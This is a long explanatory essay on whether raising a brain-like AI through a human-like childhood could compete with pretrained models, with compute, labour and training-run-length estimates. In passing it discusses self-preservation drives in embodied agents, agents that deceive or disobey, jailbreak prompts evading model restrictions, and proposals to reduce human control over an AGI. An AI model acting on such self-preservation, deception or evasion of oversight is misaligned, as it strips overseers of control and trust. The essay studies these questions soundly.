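# Is raising an AI like a child too slow to compete?

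## What does it mean to raise an AI, and what is it supposed to achieve?

Raising an AI means building a capable artificial agent by giving it something like a childhood. Its designers would start with innate drives, which are reward signals, such as curiosity or concern for others, built in before any learning. The agent would then gain its abilities and values in stages, through bodily and social experience, possibly over years. Nobody has yet brought such an agent, called a developmentally raised AI, to adult competence. Much of the interest comes from people who worry about AI safety. They hope that a sufficiently child-like machine, raised among decent people, would grow into one that people can live with, as children usually do.

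### Turing's child machine

The idea of raising an AI is about as old as the field. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, and asked how to write a program that could play it. He guessed that a machine would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage to play well. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his rate would need about fifty years, even if they threw nothing away. He wanted a quicker method. He reasoned that an adult mind comes from its initial state at birth, its education, and other experience, so he suggested programming only a child's mind and then teaching it.

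Turing proposed the child machine, whose descendants are now criticized as too slow, to save programming time. He assumed, as a first approximation, that educating it would take about as much work as educating a human child. He also didn't expect the first child machine to be a good one. The experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, then change the design and teach another, in a kind of evolution guided by the experimenter's judgment. The whole process would therefore take several times as much teaching as raising one child.

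Turing also considered teaching the machine through rewards and punishments. A reward would make the events just before it more likely to recur, and a punishment would make them less likely. But the information that reaches a pupil taught only this way cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child learning a poem would have to guess it and be punished for each wrong guess. The teacher therefore needs language as well. Turing worried less about the machine's body, because Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had shown him that education can work without the usual senses as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions.

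### The modern proposal

Turing compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. His successors mostly think instead that the child is born with a good deal of mechanism, and that human decency starts there.

David Jilk, Seth Herd and two co-authors made an early case for this in a 2017 paper on the safety of brain-like AI, meaning AI whose learning and motivation work on the same principles as the human brain's. They argued that it is appropriate, even crucial, to reason about such an AI as if it were a person, which safety researchers often warn against. They also suggested that an agent may need basic drives towards social interaction to develop its cognitive abilities at all, and that designers could try to make it friendly by working on those same drives. In a later essay, *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, Jilk recommended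 modelling artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI with human-level ability in all areas) on humans throughout, and raising it much like a child in a caring environment.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, summarizes the proposal as giving an AGI the right innate social instincts and the right life experience so that it develops prosocial goals and values.

The engineers start with the instincts. Byrnes locates human instincts in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he says steer the parts of the brain that learn. Engineers would work out the circuits behind instincts such as compassion for a friend, and write equivalents into software. If two circuits can be separated cleanly, they could weaken one, such as the one behind pleasure in other people's misfortunes, and strengthen the other. Nobody knows how to do this yet, and Byrnes expects any reconstruction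 to be partial. Roboticists have also tried a less biological approach. *From Language to Drives* (2026) describes a robot architecture that draws on language and vision models for knowledge about human purposes, and turns those purposes into drives for open-ended learning.

The agent then watches people, acts, and gets responses, and its drives determine which of these experiences it finds rewarding. Over time, this should form habits and convictions. Its prosocial values develop through this process, without designers writing them in. This makes the case for trusting the agent unusual, because its designers would not know its goals in detail and would rely on knowing where those goals came from.

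Upbringing is not enough without the right drives. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the mistake of thinking otherwise the detached lever fallacy. He compares parental kindness to a control lever on an alien ship, which does nothing once someone removes it from the machinery it controlled. In a human child, natural selection built that machinery over millions of years. An AI whose only goal is to maximise paperclips will keep that goal however lovingly it is raised.

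Another of Byrnes's reservations is that a brain-like agent keeps learning after its childhood, much as grown children in a distant city drop the habits their parents worked hard to teach. As a first rough model, he would mostly ignore the childhood and look at the agent's drives and the adult world. But he acknowledges that people from different cultures do end up with different ideas of a good life, and that an AI might do something irreversible, or rewrite itself, while it still had its childhood desires, so the childhood is worth designing. He thinks a loving human family would probably work, but doubts that it is necessary or practical.

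Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, reaches a similar recommendation from a more modest goal. Alignment is the effort to make an AI's goals and behaviour fit human values. Minai thinks complete alignment of a generally intelligent agent is impossible in principle, because the autonomy and imagination that make the agent useful also enable it to deceive and disobey. Minai's more realistic target is the standard people apply to well-behaved humans and trained animals, which is behaviour that is almost always acceptable, though not necessarily optimal, to almost everyone it affects. Minai would design agents so that they and humans can infer what the other is thinking, give the agents innate traits that make them easier to align, and include ethics in their learning from the beginning. This approach offers no guarantee, and Minai concedes that even deeply rooted values may give way under stress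 or bad influence, as they do in people.

### What raising would replace

Developers build today's leading models in a very different order. They start with pretraining, in which they train a model to predict a very large stored dataset, mostly text. The model is a network with a huge number of adjustable values, called weights. A training program shows the model a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece, and the program adjusts the weights slightly so that the piece that really came next would have had a higher probability. The program repeats this an enormous number of times. Because the data already exist, many chips can work through different parts of them at once, and no step has to wait for a person to reply. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) describes the usual pipeline as one in which the model first acquires broad capabilities, and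 developers then strengthen the behaviour they want with supervised examples and with feedback from humans or other AIs.

Minai compares late alignment to civilising an adult raised by wolves, with the added difficulty that this adult already has vast knowledge. The comparison has some merit, since hostile prompts can get past a model's restrictions, and Drechsler and Plump cite work in which further training unintentionally weakened a model's safety. These failures are evidence against late alignment, but they don't show that early alignment would hold up better. For that claim, Minai relies on an analogy with children and house-trained pets.

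### Five claimed benefits

Advocates of raising an AI like a child give five reasons for it: grounded understanding, social bonds, gradual growth under supervision, one continuous history, and the precedent of human upbringing. These reasons are fairly independent, so some might still hold for a cheaper or faster upbringing even if the rest do not.

An agent has *grounded understanding* when its concepts rest on its own interaction with the world. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, point out that humans first learn how things behave and later attach words to that knowledge, while most current robot models start from language and attach everything else to it. A child who has handled breakable things, for example, can connect the word "fragile" to that experience. The safety argument is that such an agent can better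 predict how its actions will affect objects and people, including in situations that nobody described to it. Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *A Call for Embodied AI*, support the general idea with a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein. Two kittens on a carousel received the same visual input, but only the one that could control the carousel developed normal vision.

This is decent evidence that acting matters for learning to see, at least in kittens. It doesn't show that a machine that has broken cups will be more careful with people. Pezzulo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which features of biological learning are essential and which are accidents of evolution, and that active and passive learning may lead to similar representations of some domains, such as space. Grounding also may not require a human-like body. Paolo and colleagues would count a network router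 as embodied if it senses its traffic, acts on it and learns from the result.

*Social bonds* are the attachments an agent would form to the people around it. Pezzulo and colleagues argue that in humans, caring about others and keeping to ethical constraints both depend on emotional and bodily systems that support empathy and attachment. They ask whether a developer can add such capacities late or has to build them in from the start. Jilk expects that an AI that grew up through language and human company would see itself as partly continuous with humanity, having absorbed its culture (and some of its faults). If that is right, the AI has its own reason not to hurt people, which, unlike rules enforced from outside, still applies when nobody is watching.

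But human attachment comes with other motives. Paolo and colleagues want embodied agents to care about their bonds with humans and also about their own continued existence. Self-preservation is among the most common fears about powerful AI, so a designer who copies these motives together has to hope that attachment will be the stronger one when they conflict.

The claim for *gradual growth under supervision* is mostly about the order in which an agent learns values and gains abilities. According to Minai, people learn values in stages, in forms suited to their abilities at the time, and the early lessons continue to constrain them as those abilities grow. An agent trained the same way would have some restraint before it could do much harm, and its carers could correct mistakes while they were still small. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*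 (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026) extends this idea to "autonomy-supporting parenting", in which humans gradually reduce their control over a developing AGI until they negotiate with it instead of constraining it. Mossakowski and Grass think permanent control would fail and might provoke the conflict it was meant to prevent. A reader who disagrees can still favor the gradual approach and stop handing over authority at any stage. Of all the claims, this one seems to depend least on human-like drives or a body, because it only requires that development happen in the right order and that someone supervise it.

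*One continuous history* means that an agent's experiences happen in order, over a single life, and all belong to the same self. Paolo and colleagues contrast this with learning from shuffled and randomised data. In *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025), Aydin and colleagues propose giving language models a similar history by rewriting their training text as first-person experience in a deliberate order. Mossakowski and Grass include continuity in their proposed definition of a "subject", alongside agency and the ability to form norms of one's own. The safety argument is roughly that a pretrained model learns from many authors who disagree about nearly everything, and it can produce any of their voices. An agent with one past would have one set of commitments, and later experience would build on them. This is plausible, but a consistent character could still be a bad one, and the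 claim is the least developed of the five.

The last is the *human-case argument*, that an agent built and raised like a human will behave as humans are known to behave. Jilk calls it a "devil you know" strategy. People have millennia of experience raising children and about a century of psychological research on it, but nothing comparable for an alien kind of mind. That familiarity matters a lot if nobody can prove that an AGI is safe.

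Byrnes has done the most to show what this argument requires. In its easy form, the AI falls within the human range in every respect, so everything we observe about people applies to it. He does not think any real AI will meet that condition, because it is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community, its reverse-engineered instincts will be incomplete, and its makers may well give it ten times more virtual neurons than a human skull could hold. In the harder form, researchers must first understand exactly how instincts and experience combine to produce moral intuitions, which nobody currently does, and then work out which departures from the human pattern are harmless.

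A reader who replied to Jilk's essay warned that a mind could be very close to the human one, compared with other possible minds, and still resemble a paranoid patient's while running millions of times faster. The same reader noted that human groups can restrain their dangerous members because sane people are more common and can stop any one person from taking over. Upbringing can't provide that protection, because it comes from living among equals. Someone who co-wrote the 2017 paper no longer considers the approach sufficient, partly because the instincts are so hard to reconstruct and partly because humans themselves behave badly outside the societies that keep them in check.

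The human-case argument is also the most vulnerable to cost-cutting, because every saving that makes the childhood less like a human one, even just running it faster, removes some of the reason to expect a human result.

### Competitiveness and the two clocks

A safer method of building AI is competitive if it can match rival methods in the cost and time of training and in the ability of the resulting system. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who compared eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI in 2020, assessed these separately, as training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. A method can have one without the other. A raised agent might take a decade to produce and then be better than anything else at looking after patients in a nursing home. Or a shortcut might make the upbringing cheap, but the adult agent would know only about as much as a well-educated person, while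 competing models have trained on a large share of everything people have written.

"Time to train" is ambiguous as well. Wall-clock time is time as measured in the outside world. Experienced time is the amount of life the agent has lived through, however fast its developers ran it. If they run the agent and its world at *s* times real speed, then

wall-clock time = experienced time ÷ *s*

and twenty years of experience at ten times real speed take two years. An hour of conversation with a living person, however, takes an hour on both clocks. Rivals care only about wall-clock time. The claimed benefits, if they are real, presumably depend more on experienced time, so a good deal turns on how far the two can separate before the benefits begin to suffer.

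Jilk recognizes that time is short, and describes a race that well-aligned AI must win against nuclear war, engineered pathogens and misaligned AI. Jilk also says that building a human-like AGI needs no international agreement, only some money and intelligent effort in the right direction. The main practical objection to this assumption is that if raising an AI takes years, much of it at the pace of human carers, developers who rely on pretraining will deploy systems at least as capable long before the first raised agent grows up, and the safer method will not affect which AI the world gets.

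## What would one upbringing cost in time, computing and human labour?

Suppose a developer had a brain-like agent ready to begin its childhood, with working drives and a learning algorithm as good as a child's. Neither exists, but assuming them makes the requirements fairly easy to estimate. The agent would need decades of experience, chips that do the work of a human brain for that long, and people to bring it up. The computing and the people would be cheap by the standards of today's AI companies, so the main obstacle is the time it would take.

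### Thirty years of brain-equivalent computing

The usual way to estimate the computing needed is to multiply the computing a brain does each second by the number of seconds it takes to grow up. Researchers often allow thirty years, which is roughly the time to full adulthood and close to a billion (10⁹) seconds. The figure for the brain is much less certain, because nobody knows how many arithmetic operations a computer would need to do what a brain does in one second.

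Joe Carlsmith, whose report addresses that question, counts 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. Each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second for the whole brain. Carlsmith's median estimate for matching the brain is roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Byrnes thinks the signal count is at most about 10¹⁴ a second, and considers 10¹⁴ operations a second a very conservative upper bound on what an AGI would need. Jacob Cannell, who wants to raise and test AIs in closed simulations before releasing them into the real world, uses 10¹⁶ for a brain-sized model.

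Over 10⁹ seconds, these rates add up to between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations. In 2022, Cannell estimated that the top of that range would cost under $10 million, or take about 300 years on a single graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that trains most AI models. In a later discussion of AGI timelines, another participant put a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ operations and $200,000. At that rate, 10²⁵ operations would cost almost $7 million, which agrees well with Cannell's estimate.

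| Operations per second | Who uses the figure | Total over 30 years | Cost at the later rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Byrnes, as an upper bound | 10²³ | about $70,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith, as a median | 10²⁴ | about $700,000 |
| 10¹⁶ | Cannell | 10²⁵ | about $7 million |

AI companies already use more computing to train a single model than an upbringing would take. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that this figure includes training after pretraining, and a reply there points out that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only most of the models. An upbringing would take between a thousandth and a tenth of 10²⁶ operations, though the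 gap may be narrower than this suggests because many of the models used considerably less.

The chips may run slower than Cannell assumes, though. His estimate of 300 GPU-years requires each chip to do about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, and GPUs get near that speed only when they multiply large grids of numbers with few zeros in them. A brain is sparsely connected, so a grid that represents its connections is mostly zeros. One person replying to Byrnes argued that this raises the requirement on ordinary chips to about 10¹⁷ operations a second, and that the chips would be short of memory bandwidth anyway. A computer engineer in the same discussion assumed 68 billion neurons with a thousand connections each, calculated that storing the connections alone would take 68 terabytes, and guessed that enough GPUs and their supporting equipment would cost $50 million.

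Byrnes thinks calculations like these copy the brain too literally. Some small circuits of neurons only keep a rhythm, and a programmer could replace thirty such neurons with one line of code that computes a sine wave. Nobody knows how much of the brain allows this kind of shortcut. But even the pessimistic figure of 10¹⁷ operations a second isn't prohibitive. Over thirty years it comes to about 10²⁶ operations, roughly the upper limit Kaplan gives for most of the year's Claude models.

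A project would also need more than one childhood. Turing expected to teach several child machines before getting a good one. Byrnes guesses that one or two full-length runs might be enough, after many smaller experiments, partly because developers can often salvage a model that has gone wrong halfway. A critic of Cannell's plan argued that an agent growing up in a closed simulation needs company, and that if developers simulate its companions in the same detail, the computing needed grows with the population. At Cannell's rate, a village of a hundred would take 10²⁷ operations. Cannell replied that building the simulated world takes little computing compared with running the agent, and that open-world video games already do most of what is needed. But the characters in those games don't have minds of human size, so his reply addresses the simulated surroundings better than the companions.

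### How many words a child hears

One upbringing would need little computing, mainly because thirty years is so little experience by machine-learning standards. The organisers of BabyLM, an annual competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, compare a thirteen-year-old with Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind trained in 2022. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words), well over 10,000 for every word the child has heard. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) notes that current models typically train on trillions of words.

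A child who hears 100 million words in thirteen years hears about 21,000 a day. At that rate, the child would need roughly 180,000 years to hear all of Chinchilla's training text.

The ratio of 10,000 compares only amounts of language. Children also see and handle the things people talk about, and get replies when they speak, so the ratio probably overstates the difference in total information. It still describes a real difference in how much language each learner needs to talk well.

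Brains may learn language from fewer words than AI models partly by doing more computing for each word. A participant in the discussion with Byrnes estimated that the brain's language areas do about 10²² operations by adulthood, while OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model. That is about 30 times as many, a far smaller difference than the difference in words. If this is roughly right, a developer might be able to reduce the data needed by using more computing, which is easier to supply than data for a raised agent.

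### What models learn from a child's share of text

BabyLM, a competition that began in 2023, is the most direct attempt to find out how far existing methods get on that much language. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words in the Strict track, or 10 million in the Strict-Small track. The organisers supply a collection of text, but entrants can assemble their own. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) lists the contents of the 100-million-word version for the 2025 round, which included 29 million words of speech to children, 26 million from children's stories and 20 million from film subtitles. Most of the rest was simplified encyclopedia text and adult conversation.

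A model may go through its text up to ten times. The organisers introduced this limit in 2025 because extra passes had improved scores the year before, giving teams with more computers an advantage, and because no child hears the same material hundreds of times. Ten passes still expose the model to a billion words, about ten times as many as a child gets. The rules don't directly limit the number of computing operations, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out.

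In the first round, the best of more than thirty entries beat leading large language models on tests of grammar and language understanding. Wilcox et al. (2025) conclude that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized dataset, but not yet through mechanisms that a psychologist would find plausible in a child.

The entries that tried to imitate childhood did less well. Curriculum learning, which presents training material in a deliberate order, usually from easy to hard, was the most popular approach in 2025 but again not among the most effective. Charpentier and colleagues report that the best results mostly came from changes to the model's architecture or training objective. One winning model was a diffusion model, which learns by restoring damaged text, and another divided its work among specialised sub-networks.

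The 2025 round also had an Interaction track, in which a larger language model, the teacher, could respond to what the student model wrote. In the organisers' baseline, the student read the first half of a passage and wrote a continuation, which the teacher revised for grammar, coherence and relevance. The student trained on the corrected passage, then trained to prefer the teacher's version to its own. It went through twenty rounds of this with different text.

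Scores in the Interaction track were generally lower than in the Strict track, where models learn only by reading. Some interactive entries still beat the baseline, and one that used reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, was among the competition's overall winners. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports discouraging results for dialogue and, according to its subtitle, for reinforcement learning inspired by child development. For 2026 the organisers dropped the separate Interaction and image-and-text tracks and allowed both kinds of training in the main ones.

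I would be a mistake to read these results as evidence against upbringing in general.

The teacher in these experiments was a program that corrected written text, and the student had no body, no drives and no desire to communicate. But the experiments are still evidence against the idea that today's learning algorithms would learn as efficiently as children if they received material in a child-like order or child-like feedback.

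The models also cannot reliably pick up a new task from a written prompt, an ability that matters more for adult competence than grammar does. The organisers wanted to replace some of the tests that require extra training with simple prompts, but found that the models had seen too little text for this to work reliably. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which the internal mechanism for this ability appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which a person would need several centuries to hear.

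### Paying the carers

In *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, Stefik and Price (2024) compare the cost of safe learning environments for embodied AIs with what parents spend raising children. They expect the robots to be a significant expense too, and leave open how to arrange the large amount of "parenting" and "teaching" involved. They don't give a price, but a rough one is easy to work out.

If an adult is with the agent for fourteen waking hours a day until it is eighteen, the upbringing takes about 92,000 hours of human labour, or nearly three full-time jobs for eighteen years. At $25 an hour, including overheads, that labour costs $2.3 million. Few children get that much adult attention. With three hours of close attention a day, and the agent playing alone or learning from recorded material the rest of the time, the total falls to about 20,000 hours and $500,000. Employing psychologists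 at $100 an hour for all 92,000 hours would cost about $9 million.

The wage is a guess, but even the most expensive version costs about as much as Cannell's computing. At the later rate for computing, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs nearly $70 million, so carers for one agent would be a small part of an AI company's budget. Carers for many agents would be expensive, because each additional agent raised by its own carers adds the full amount again.

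Byrnes doubts that an AGI would need tens of thousands of hours of handling objects and chatting with people. He expects programmers to train it with videos, books and virtual environments, and to add a little real-world practice at the end. This would save most of the wages but remove much of the human company that is supposed to make the agent safe.

### A learner as efficient as a child

All of these figures depend on an algorithm that learns as much from a year of experience as a child does. Ajeya Cotra, who used the lifetime calculation as one of several ways to forecast advanced AI, didn't expect developers to have such an algorithm. She multiplied the brain's 10²⁴ operations by a factor centred on 1,000 to allow for computers being less efficient than brains. Even then, she gave the method only 5% of the weight in her forecast, partly because existing neural networks need so much data.

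Byrnes objects that Carlsmith's figures already convert neurons into computer operations, so a further penalty for human engineering counts the same thing twice. He also argues that an algorithm that works like the brain's should need about as much data as the brain does. He guesses that the factor would end up well below one. This is reasonable, but he is describing what would follow if researchers discovered the brain's learning algorithm, and he says that nobody knows yet how it works.

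The computing that researchers have already used suggests that they still lack the right algorithm. DeepMind trained AlphaStar with about 10²³ operations, enough for a whole childhood by the lowest estimate, and the resulting program only plays the video game StarCraft II. Cannell is encouraged by VPT, an agent that he says reached expert level in the game Minecraft after the equivalent of ten years of human play. People get good at Minecraft in less time than that, and children also learn nearly everything else in their first ten years.

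It matters a lot whether the inefficiency is in computing or in experience. A thousand times more computing would raise the total from 10²⁴ operations to 10²⁷ and cost about $700 million, which the largest companies could afford. A thousand times more experience would amount to 30,000 years, and carers for the equivalent of a thousand childhoods would cost over $2 billion even at $25 an hour.

Attempts to build developmental AI have not come near adulthood. Stefik and Price judged that the systems demonstrated by 2024 could do no more than children who were not yet toddlers. ITALK, a robotics project on language learning, stopped at a stage comparable to about two years of age. According to Stefik and Price, later systems would have to learn three things that robots had not: to communicate by pointing and following another's gaze, to talk purposefully as children do at about three, and to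 read. They also note that experiments on robot play had only studied robots playing alone, so the robots had no one to point things out to.

In early 2024, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) made a bolder comparison when it presented Tong Tong, a virtual child living in a simulated home, and likened its abilities to those of a three- or four-year-old. Such an age label describes performance on particular tasks. It doesn't mean that the agent lived through three or four years, or that it would become an adult after another fifteen.

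Byrnes guesses that after a breakthrough, engineers would need three to six years to turn a rough first version of a brain-like algorithm into dependable large-scale software, a little less than deep learning took between 2012 and 2019. The childhood could start only after that, so a thirty-year upbringing at human speed would produce its first adult 33 to 36 years after the breakthrough. Cannell expects twenty years of experience to be enough, which would reduce the total to 23 to 26 years. Even a company that could afford the chips and the carers would have to wait that long, unless it could run the childhood faster or divide it among copies.

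## Why would a slow upbringing lose to faster methods?

A company that starts raising an agent today has to choose the agent's learning algorithm and drives now, and may have to keep them for twenty years. Meanwhile, its rivals can keep buying better chips and adopting better algorithms. When the agent is nineteen, they can train a model in a few months using everything the field has learned since. The raised agent would be ready later than that model, and its design would be two decades out of date.

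For ordinary training runs, the disadvantage of being out of date grows much faster than the length of the project, so doubling the length more than doubles the disadvantage.

### How long a training run can be

In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) imagine a researcher with a fixed budget who must finish training a model by a certain date. The researcher buys chips once, when training starts, and runs them until the deadline. Starting earlier leaves more time for training, but starting later gets better chips for the same money.

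Suppose the computing that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate *g* per year. A run that starts at time *S* and ends at the deadline *T* then gets, for each dollar,

F = H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)

where H₀ is the computing that a dollar's worth of chips could do in a year at time zero. To find the best start, imagine putting it off by one day. The chips get better by a fraction *g* × 1 day, and the run loses one day out of *T − S*. The delay pays as long as *g* is larger than 1 ÷ (*T − S*), which means as long as the run is longer than 1/*g*. The best length is therefore

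L = 1/g

and any longer run will lose to one that costs the same, starts later and ends on the same day.

In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues estimated that the computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.46 years. This makes *g* about 0.28 and *L* about 3.6 years. An algorithm that needs half as much computing for the same result has the same effect as doubling the computing a dollar buys. Effective compute counts improvements in both chips and algorithms, so its growth rate is the sum of the two rates. An older estimate, that algorithms had become 44 times more efficient in seven years, brought the best length down to 1.2 years. Including budget growth, which gives researchers who wait more money to spend, brought it down to 6.5 months.

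Their organisation, Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, updated the estimates in 2025. It put progress in algorithms at 3x a year and progress in chips at 1.35x. It left out growing budgets, because developers can now add new chips in the middle of a run. Converting the yearly multiples into continuous rates gives

g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40

and *L* is then about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The rate for algorithms is uncertain, with a range of 2x to 6x. At 6x the best length is only 5.7 months, and at 2x it is about a year.

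Developers are getting close to this limit. Training time grew about 1.4x a year among 38 leading language models released since 2020, and Epoch AI expected training time to reach the limit around May 2027.

### The penalty for going over

The same model gives the cost of running for too long. A run of *D* years that ends at the deadline gets effective compute in proportion to D × e^(−gD). Dividing this by the amount for the best length gives

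share of the best attainable effective compute = gD × e^(1 − gD)

With *g* at 1.40, a one-year run gets 94% of the best attainable amount, a two-year run gets 46%, a five-year run gets 1.7%, and a twenty-year run gets less than one part in ten billion. The first few extra months lose little, so developers can be careless about them, but the exponential term dominates in longer runs.

Byrnes disputes the claim that algorithms improve by 3x a year. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he argues that such figures mix several kinds of progress. He sets aside the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and estimates that other improvements to the core learning algorithm add up to less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year. The Transformer's advantage over older designs grows with the size of the model, and Byrnes thinks Epoch AI's method counts this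 growth as new progress, even in years when nobody changed the algorithm. He says he is not an expert on the subject and has never trained a language model.

As a check, he looks at nanochat, a program that trains a model to match GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, for $73. Training GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000. He guesses that this 600-fold saving comes from four factors: 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from tuning the software and 8x from better training text.

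| Yearly improvement | Best length | Share at 2 years | Share at 5 years | Share at 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips 1.35x, algorithms 6x | 5.7 months | 17% | 0.08% | effectively zero |
| Chips 1.35x, algorithms 3x | 8.6 months | 46% | 1.7% | effectively zero |
| Chips 1.35x, algorithms 1.3x | 21 months | 99% | 46% | 0.04% |
| Chips 1.35x, algorithms unchanged | 40 months | 90% | 91% | 4% |

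If Byrnes is right, a five-year upbringing looks much better, but a twenty-year one is still far too long by this measure. His lower rate also slightly understates the disadvantage of a slow project, because a rival that relies on pretraining benefits from better text and better-tuned software as well as from better core algorithms. His example of a 600-fold saving in seven years is about 2.5x a year, and at that rate the best length is 13 months.

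The pace may also have increased since Epoch AI's update. METR investigated Anthropic's internal research for eleven weeks to produce its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. Benchmark scores don't measure algorithmic efficiency directly, but if the growth rate of efficiency had risen by the same factor, 3x a year would have become 8x, and the best length would be five months. Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

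### How well an upbringing fits the model

The model assumes that a developer fixes the training method at the start. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which the developer can save a half-trained model, move it to newer chips and continue training. At the 2022 growth rates, the best training length is 3.6 years if only chips and budgets improve. It falls to 10.2 months if algorithms improve too and the developer has to keep the old one. So most of the penalty for a long training run comes from the old algorithm, which newer chips can't fix.

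An upbringing fits this part of the model fairly well. A ten-year-old agent's habits and memories would be stored in weights that only work with the algorithm that produced them. Its developer could avoid some of the penalty by upgrading the agent partway through its upbringing, if the upgrade preserved its character.

The model also assumes that more effective compute means a better result, which is a poor fit for an upbringing. AI companies can already afford the computing for one, and giving the agent a thousand times more chips would not give it a thousand times more upbringing. If some brain-like algorithm can reach adult competence with 10²⁴ operations, it will do so however large or small that amount of computing is considered by then. The 1.7% in the table therefore does not mean that an agent raised for five years would be 1.7% as capable as its rivals.

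A later upbringing would not overtake an earlier one, either. In the model, a late run wins by doing more computing in less time. Agents growing up at human speed cannot do this, because renting more chips does not shorten an hour's conversation with a carer. If two agents each need twenty years, the one that starts first finishes first. Only methods that can spread their work across many chips at once can start later and still finish first. Sevilla and colleagues point out that developers who rent their chips have a reason to wait as long as possible and then train briefly on a very large number of them.

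The calculation does show how much rivals' resources would grow during a childhood. At Epoch AI's rates, a dollar buys about 1,100 times more effective compute after five years. After twenty years the figure is over a trillion, but that isn't a reliable forecast. Byrnes argues, for example, that tuning software for particular chips can't keep producing exponential gains, because no one can use more than 100% of a chip. Still, even a small part of that growth would let rivals try things that are far too expensive today. The objection depends on whether they could turn the extra computing into abilities that a human-like adult lacks, and the leading companies have been very good at that for the last several years.

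### Do developers really plan this way?

In 2023, a participant in a mentoring programme for students tested the model against 95 past training runs and concluded, with more than 95% confidence, that developers had not chosen the length of their runs as the model describes. On average, they used chips two and a half years out of date, so they got about half the computing they could have had for the same money. If they had been trading time against better chips, the longer runs in any given year should have used less efficient chips. This pattern appeared only in 2016, for which there were only four runs. Some researchers also said they found progress too hard to predict to plan around.

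The limits held up better than the explanation for them. The longest run in the data lasted six months, which exceeded the strictest limit, 5.4 months, but none of the others. This is weak support, as the test's author acknowledged, because many other theories would also predict that runs last less than a year. A member of Sevilla's organisation later replied that developers mostly weigh the gains from more training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but still expected a practical limit of about a year. This explanation sounds more like how companies behave, but it doesn't help a twenty-year project, which would be absent from the market for all twenty years.

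One of the test's criticisms is also much weaker when the run is very long. New chips come out every one to two years, so someone planning a three-month run usually gains nothing by waiting. A twenty-year childhood would span ten or more generations of chips, and over that period the model's smooth curve is a reasonable approximation.

### Each attempt takes a generation

Even without rivals, a slow upbringing would make it hard to learn from mistakes. The first agent raised with artificial social drives will probably have a fault. If the fault only becomes clear in adulthood, each round of Turing's cycle of teaching and redesign takes twenty years. Suppose, for illustration, that each design has a one in three chance of producing an agent that is safe to release. A developer who tries one design at a time will need three attempts on average, or sixty years.

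According to The Indian Express, METR identified three unreleased Anthropic models whose training runs finished between July and October 2026. At that pace, a developer gets more attempts in one year than a twenty-year upbringing allows in a century. Some of those attempts may be minor variations on each other, but the company still finds out within weeks whether a change has worked.

Long projects also have more time to go wrong. Sevilla and colleagues note that bugs force developers to throw away half-finished runs. They also cite the logbook for OPT, a language model that Meta trained on 128 machines, where training never ran for more than a day or two before equipment broke and needed attention. Restoring a saved copy solves most hardware problems, for a raised agent as for a language model. But if the designers discover when the agent is ten that they got one of its innate drives wrong,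 they may lose ten years of work. Sevilla and colleagues also borrow an idea from portfolio theory, that investors should avoid locking up their money in long projects when the future is uncertain. That advice would count against an upbringing that takes years.

Advocates of an upbringing could reasonably reply that a developer can raise ten designs at once, which would cost about $160 million even with the most expensive carers and computing. If each design had an independent one in three chance of turning out well, the chance that at least one did would be 98%. But the chances would not be independent, because ten designs based on the same mistaken theory of compassion would probably all fail in the same way. The developer would also need a reliable way to tell which of the ten adults had turned out well.

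Developers could also go back to an earlier copy of the AI, which human parents can't do with a child. If the AI was troubled at sixteen, they could start again from a copy made at ten and lose six years instead of sixteen. This works only if the trouble started after the copy was made.

Byrnes offers the most hopeful reply in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He expects a future kind of AI to need very little computing to get from a blank state to general intelligence, which would let researchers test ideas much faster than they can with language models. Needing less computing would help with the early experiments, but it would not shorten a test that requires years of contact with people. Byrnes himself takes the bottleneck of conversation with a live human seriously.

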